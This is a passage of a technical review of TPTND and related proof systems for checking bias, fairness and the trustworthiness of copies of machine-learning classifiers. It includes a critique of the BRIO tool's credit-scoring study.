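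The paper ends by proposing that, for a process to be known to be trustworthy, it must pass after n runs and keep passing however many runs follow. A die that shows each face once and then only sixes passes at first but later fails, so it is not known to be trustworthy. Kubyshkina and Primiero's positive example is a die that cycles through 1 to 6 in order forever, and they admit that no real die does this. With the 95% threshold, a real die could hardly ever qualify, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that even a perfectly fair die will, with probability 1, cross that threshold again and again if checked after every throw. A fixed tolerance avoids this problem, because a fair die eventually stays within it.

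### Modelling the programs, and checking the proofs by machine

TPTND describes only the outputs of programs, while Genco and Primiero's 2023 λ-calculus models the programs themselves. In the λ-calculus, the program under test and the experiment that runs it several times and evaluates trust are both expressions that compute something. This makes the λ-calculus a better starting point for building a checker. But it has no built-in counterparts of +, × and →, so TPTND is more convenient for reasoning about compound outputs.

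D'Asaro and colleagues propose to base their planned Coq version on the λ-calculus and to extend the existing Coq protocol for non-probabilistic trust with a probabilistic reasoning library such as Polaris. Kubyshkina and Primiero link to an early software tool that compares a system's observed behaviour with its intended behaviour, but the tool does not verify the theorems. A Coq version would have to replace the inequality behind output preservation, because it could not be proved in Coq.

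## Checking classifiers for bias and unfairness, and the uses so far

A classifier is a program that assigns labels, such as "creditworthy", to people or things. The Trust rule can check how often a classifier uses one label. A user may also want to know whether its labels are skewed overall, whether it treats similar people alike, or whether a retrained version is as good as the original. Primiero and his co-authors have adapted TPTND to all three questions.

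### Bias in labels

Primiero and D'Asaro (2022), in *Proof-checking bias in labeling methods*, present TPTND-KL. A term in this version is a data point, such as a person's record, and its type is the label that the classifier gives it. The user states a fair distribution Γ and compares it with the distribution Δ that the classifier actually produces. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

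`D_KL(Δ ‖ Γ) = Σ Δ(α) · log₂(Δ(α) / Γ(α))`

For each label α, the user divides the observed share by the fair share, takes the logarithm, and weights it by the observed share. The sum is 0 if the distributions match and grows as they move apart. It covers all the labels at once. If the sum exceeds a threshold π, the user can derive bias:

```
Γ :: fair_distribution     Δ ⊢ t : α_f     D_KL(Δ ‖ Γ) > π
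------------------------------------------------------------ IB
                  Γ, Δ ⊢ Bias(t : α_f)
```

In Primiero and D'Asaro's example, a fair distribution is one third male and two thirds female, and the classifier labels 60 of 140 people male and 80 female. The divergence is

`3/7 · log₂(9/7) + 4/7 · log₂(6/7) ≈ 0.155 − 0.127 = 0.028`

They set π to 0.2, so they call the classifier fair. This test is very loose. It would pass a classifier that labelled 82 of the 140 people male, although one that followed the reference would label 82 or more male only about once in a billion samples.

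The rule also ignores sample size, since 6 males out of 14 give the same divergence as 60 out of 140. The Trust rule with the usual 95% threshold would give UTrust for 60 out of 140, because the gap of 0.095 exceeds 0.078. A user who prefers the divergence can get nearly the same test for two labels by setting π to 2.77/n, which comes from the standard likelihood-ratio test. For 140 people, π is then 0.020, and the classifier counts as biased.

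The elimination rule has a different problem because it treats a divergence as a distance between two probabilities. Given a Bias verdict, it excludes all probabilities within ε of the fair value a, where ε is the divergence. If a label should appear 1% of the time but appears 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.21, so the rule excludes every probability up to 0.22, including the observed 10%.

Primiero and D'Asaro themselves list less arbitrary thresholds as future work, along with bias that involves several attributes at once.

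### Fairness towards individuals

A bank could approve the expected share of women and still refuse a particular woman who would have got the loan as a man. To reason about individual cases, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, introduced TNDPQ, short for Typed Natural Deduction for Probabilistic Queries. Its judgements look like this:

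`Age: 27, Gender: f, Marital status: married + divorced |~ Loan: yes_0.60`

The left side of the judgement is a data point, here a woman of 27 who is married or divorced. The right side contains a target variable, one of its values, and the probability that the classifier assigns to that value. The judgement has no number of runs because it represents the classifier's prediction, not a sample of its behaviour.

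The rules follow conditional probability, so a user can take a query apart. Suppose that the classifier gives a divorced woman a probability of only 0.40, and that 45% of the women in question are married and 10% divorced. The probability for a married woman must then be

`(0.60 · 0.55 − 0.40 · 0.10) / 0.45 ≈ 0.64`

so the 0.60 for the mixed group hid a large difference. TNDPQ can also add up the probabilities of two alternative routes to an outcome, which TPTND cannot do.

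All this assumes the classifier can answer a query about an incomplete description. An ordinary credit-scoring model needs a value for every input. If the query leaves out gender, the user has to decide how to handle the missing value, for instance by averaging over men and women.

#### Weakening as a fairness check

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some assumptions still follows after someone adds another. This principle is called Weakening. It fails for probabilities, because a new fact about an applicant can change the prediction. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, therefore allow it only if the new attribute is independent of the target, given what the description already contains:

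```
σ |~ t : β_p
-------------------   if a and t are independent given σ
σ, a : α |~ t : β_p
```

If a is a protected attribute such as gender, this is a fairness check. Individual fairness, as they define it, means that the classifier gives the same output to data points that differ only in the protected attribute. If the probability stays at 0.60 whether the user adds "female" or "male" to an applicant's description, the classifier is individually fair to that applicant with respect to gender.

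Intersectionality concerns combinations of protected attributes. Ceragioli and Primiero give a training set of 680 people in which each of two attributes looks harmless alone. With gender and marital status standing in for their abstract attributes, the share of people who got a loan is:

| | Married | Unmarried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 240 (75%) | 79% |
| Men | 180 of 240 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 79% |
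| All | 79% | 79% | 79% |

A classifier that learns these rates treats women like men and married people like unmarried people, but it disadvantages unmarried women and married men.

This failure arises only because each check leaves the other attribute out of the description. Once marital status is included, comparing a married woman with a married man reveals the gap. A classifier that passes for each attribute on every full description also passes for the pair, because changing gender first and marital status second leaves the output the same at each step. A user can therefore avoid the failure by keeping all the protected attributes in the description and varying them one at a time.

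#### Causal labels

A user could test independence by querying the classifier with every combination of values. Ceragioli and Primiero instead derive it from a causal graph, which they write into the judgement as labels. The symbol ▷ means "is an immediate cause of":

`Age ▷ Marital status, Age ▷ Income, Age ▷ Loan, Income ▷ Loan`

`Age: 27, Income: 40K |~ Loan: yes_0.60`

Here the first line belongs on the left of the judgement, with the age and income. The user may add an attribute if neither it nor the target directly causes the other and the description blocks every path between them. A known variable blocks a path if it is an intermediate step or a common cause. But a common effect blocks the path only if the description omits both it and everything it causes.

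In this graph, marital status is connected to the loan only through age. The description includes age, so the user may add "married" and keep the 0.60. If the description left out age, the user could not keep the 0.60 after adding "married", because being married suggests that an applicant is older, and age affects the loan.

Common effects make the check less intuitive. Suppose gender and education both affect income, and education affects the loan. Among people with the same income, women may be better educated on average, because they needed more education to earn as much. If the description includes income but not education, gender then becomes informative about the loan. Adding a protected attribute to the description can have the same effect, so the user has to repeat the check each time they add one.

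The user must supply the whole graph, including the arrows into the classifier's decision. This is a serious limitation for an opaque program, because an auditor usually wants to find out whether gender directly affects the decision, and the user must already have that answer to apply the rule. The graph is more useful as a prediction to test. If it implies that adding "married" changes nothing, but the classifier's answer does change, then either the graph is wrong or the classifier is using marital status in a way the user did not expect. If the rule does not allow a step, that doesn't prove unfairness, because the effects along two open paths can cancel out.

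#### Counterfactual fairness

Changing one attribute and holding everything else fixed can produce an unrealistic comparison. If gender affects people's careers, a male applicant would probably have had a different income as a woman. A classifier is counterfactually fair if it would have given him the same output in that case.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, check this by changing the protected attribute, keeping the features it does not affect and dropping those it does. Their applicant is a married man with a SAT score of 1100, a PhD, five years' experience and an income of 65,000. The classifier gives him a 0.60 probability of a loan. To test what would happen if he were divorced, they query the classifier about a divorced man with the same SAT score and degree. They leave out experience and income, which depend on marital status in their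 graph. The probability is again 0.60, so the classifier passes the check for this applicant.

The derivation checks whether the new description is a proper counterfactual. It starts from the query about the divorced man and adds the original description and the intervention "marital status becomes divorced". Cut rules then remove whatever the intervention accounts for: the new marital status, the causal arrows that do not lead into it, and the feature values that it does not affect. If anything remains, such as an income of 65,000, the description is not a proper counterfactual. The user then compares the two probabilities, exactly or within a threshold.

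However, the procedure compares a full description with a shorter one, so it can appear to show unfairness even when nothing about the applicant has changed. Suppose that his income is unusually high for someone with his degree, and that without it the classifier would give him 0.50. If the user "changes" his marital status from married to married, the rules still drop his income and experience, and the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Dropping the same features from both descriptions avoids this, but it also discards details that distinguish the applicant from others.

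Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, address cases where it is impossible to compare two people who differ only in a protected feature. For example, if the law allows only women to take a three-month parental leave, there is no otherwise identical man to compare with a woman on such leave. They call a decision fair if at least one minimal set of features that explains it contains no protected feature. Their method needs logical constraints between features instead of a causal graph.

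### Trusting a copy of a system

A bank that has checked one credit model may train a different algorithm on the same data, or retrain the same algorithm on data from a local branch. Ceragioli and Primiero call either result a copy, and define four grades of trustworthiness by comparing the copy's probabilities with the original's. All but the strictest grade require the user to choose which output values matter. For software that rates hepatitis as absent, minor, moderate, major or extreme, the user might choose the last three.

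| Grade | What the copy must do | Survives combining queries | Survives taking them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiably Trustworthy | give every value the same probability | yes | yes |
| Equally Trustworthy | give the relevant values the same probability | yes | yes |
| Weakly Trustworthy | give the relevant values at least the same probability, and rule out exactly the same values | only without negation | no |
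| Almost Trustworthy | give the relevant values at least the same probability | only without negation | no |

A Justifiably Trustworthy copy is also Equally and Weakly Trustworthy, and a copy with either of those grades is Almost Trustworthy. A copy can be Equally Trustworthy without being Weakly Trustworthy, and vice versa. If every value is relevant, all four grades coincide, because probabilities add up to 1, so none can rise unless another falls.

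The two lower grades fail under negation because a higher probability for "major" means a lower one for "not major". Splitting a query into its parts fails for a similar reason. Suppose the original and the copy both give "major or extreme" a probability of 0.6, but the original gives "major" 0.2 and the copy gives it 0.3. The copy then gives "extreme" only 0.3, against the original's 0.4, so it understates the worst case.

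These results avoid the error in TPTND's output-preservation theorem because they require exact equality or a one-sided inequality, with no margin. But two separately trained models will rarely agree exactly, so few real copies would qualify for either of the top two grades. If the user allowed small differences, those differences could add up again as the user combined queries.

The lower grades have the opposite weakness. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that a chain of Almost Trustworthy copies can drift indefinitely. If each copy moves half the probability of "absent" to "extreme", a patient's probability of "absent" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 after three copies, though every copy is Almost Trustworthy with respect to the one before.

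These grades also don't ensure that a copy preserves fairness. Suppose a credit model gives a man and an otherwise identical woman a 0.60 probability of "yes", and its copy gives the man 0.80 and the woman 0.60. If "yes" is the relevant value, the copy is Weakly Trustworthy for both applicants, but it has introduced a gender gap. Ceragioli and Primiero leave the preservation of fairness to further research.

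### The BRIO software

The examples so far are invented. *BRIOxAlkemy* (Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2023) describes software for real data that the BRIO project developed with the company Alkemy. The user uploads a data set with the classifier's outputs and marks a feature as sensitive. The tool then compares the outputs for each group with a reference distribution, or compares the groups with each other. If it finds a difference between groups, it can repeat the comparison within subgroups, such as people with the same credit history, to check whether another feature explains the difference.

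LUCI Lab's *Logics for algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* calls the software "grounded in logical tools such as TPTND". The software's connection to TPTND is that both compare frequencies. The Python classes that Coraglia and colleagues describe compute frequencies, distances and thresholds, but none of them builds or checks a derivation, so the tool flags possible bias without producing a proof.

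The tool also measures distance differently from TPTND-KL. It puts the reference distribution first in the Kullback-Leibler formula, whereas Primiero and D'Asaro put the observed one first, and it rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. To compare groups, it uses either total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any output, or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of Kullback-Leibler.

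Users can set the threshold themselves or let the tool calculate one between 0.005 and 0.05, with stricter values for larger groups and for features with more classes. The printed formula makes sense only if the counts are first scaled to between 0 and 1. With raw counts of two classes and 140 people, the strict setting gives a threshold of about −6.3.

The same range of thresholds applies to measures with very different scales. If approval rates are near 50%, a threshold of 0.05 flags gaps above 5 percentage points under total variation, but only gaps above about 26 points under Jensen-Shannon. Total variation is also prone to false alarms in small groups. If two groups of 50 people have the same 50% chance of approval, their observed approval rates will differ by more than 5 points about 62% of the time.

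#### The credit-scoring study

The most detailed application is by Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*. They trained a scoring model on the German Credit data set, a standard benchmark with 1,000 records, 20 input variables and a label for whether the person defaulted. They counted scores of 550 or more as good. The model's AUC was 0.8, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen defaulter 80% of the time.

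They tested gender, four age brackets and foreign-worker status, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the strict threshold setting. Near a 50% approval rate, this setting does not flag gaps below roughly 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the exact threshold. They used six financial features, such as credit history and savings, for the subgroup comparisons.

The tool combines the flagged differences into a "hazard" for each sensitive feature. The hazard increases with the share of people affected and with how far the divergence exceeds the threshold. An overall risk value averages the tests. To get a baseline, the team ran the same analysis on the actual defaults in the data:

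| Feature | Hazard in the data | Hazard in the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
| Foreign-worker status | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Overall risk | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

Coraglia and colleagues conclude that the model is generally fair, because it adds little to the bias already in the data. The separate rows support a less favourable reading, since the hazards for gender and age rose considerably. The overall value barely moved because the hazard for foreign-worker status fell, which does not help older or younger applicants. The baseline is also lenient, since a model that reproduced every disparity in the data would pass.

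The subgroup comparisons involved few people. Even if each of the six financial features had only two values, combining them all would split 1,000 people into 64 subgroups averaging about 16 people each. The 2023 version of the tool skips subgroups of fewer than 30 by default. The team reports that some subgroups for foreign-worker status were empty, and gives no margins of error for the hazards.

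They also varied the cut-off score and estimated the bank's profit at each value, assuming that a fixed 20% of the credit to bad payers would be lost. A cut-off of around 620 gave a good balance between profit and fairness risk. This use of the tool is practical because a bank can change a cut-off without retraining its model.

#### Has anyone deployed it?

Neither the papers nor the project's web pages document a case in which an organisation used TPTND or BRIO to check a system in service and acted on the result. The credit-scoring study comes closest. Two of its authors work at CRIF, a credit-information company, but the team used public benchmark data and built the model for the study.

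Primiero and three of his co-authors list an affiliation with MIRAI, a company that develops BRIO. Politecnico di Torino describes Primiero as MIRAI's co-founder and Chief Research Officer, so the study is not an independent evaluation of the tool. MIRAI also has a toolbox for assessing machine-learning systems, and Ceragioli and Primiero plan to add a module to it for checking copies.
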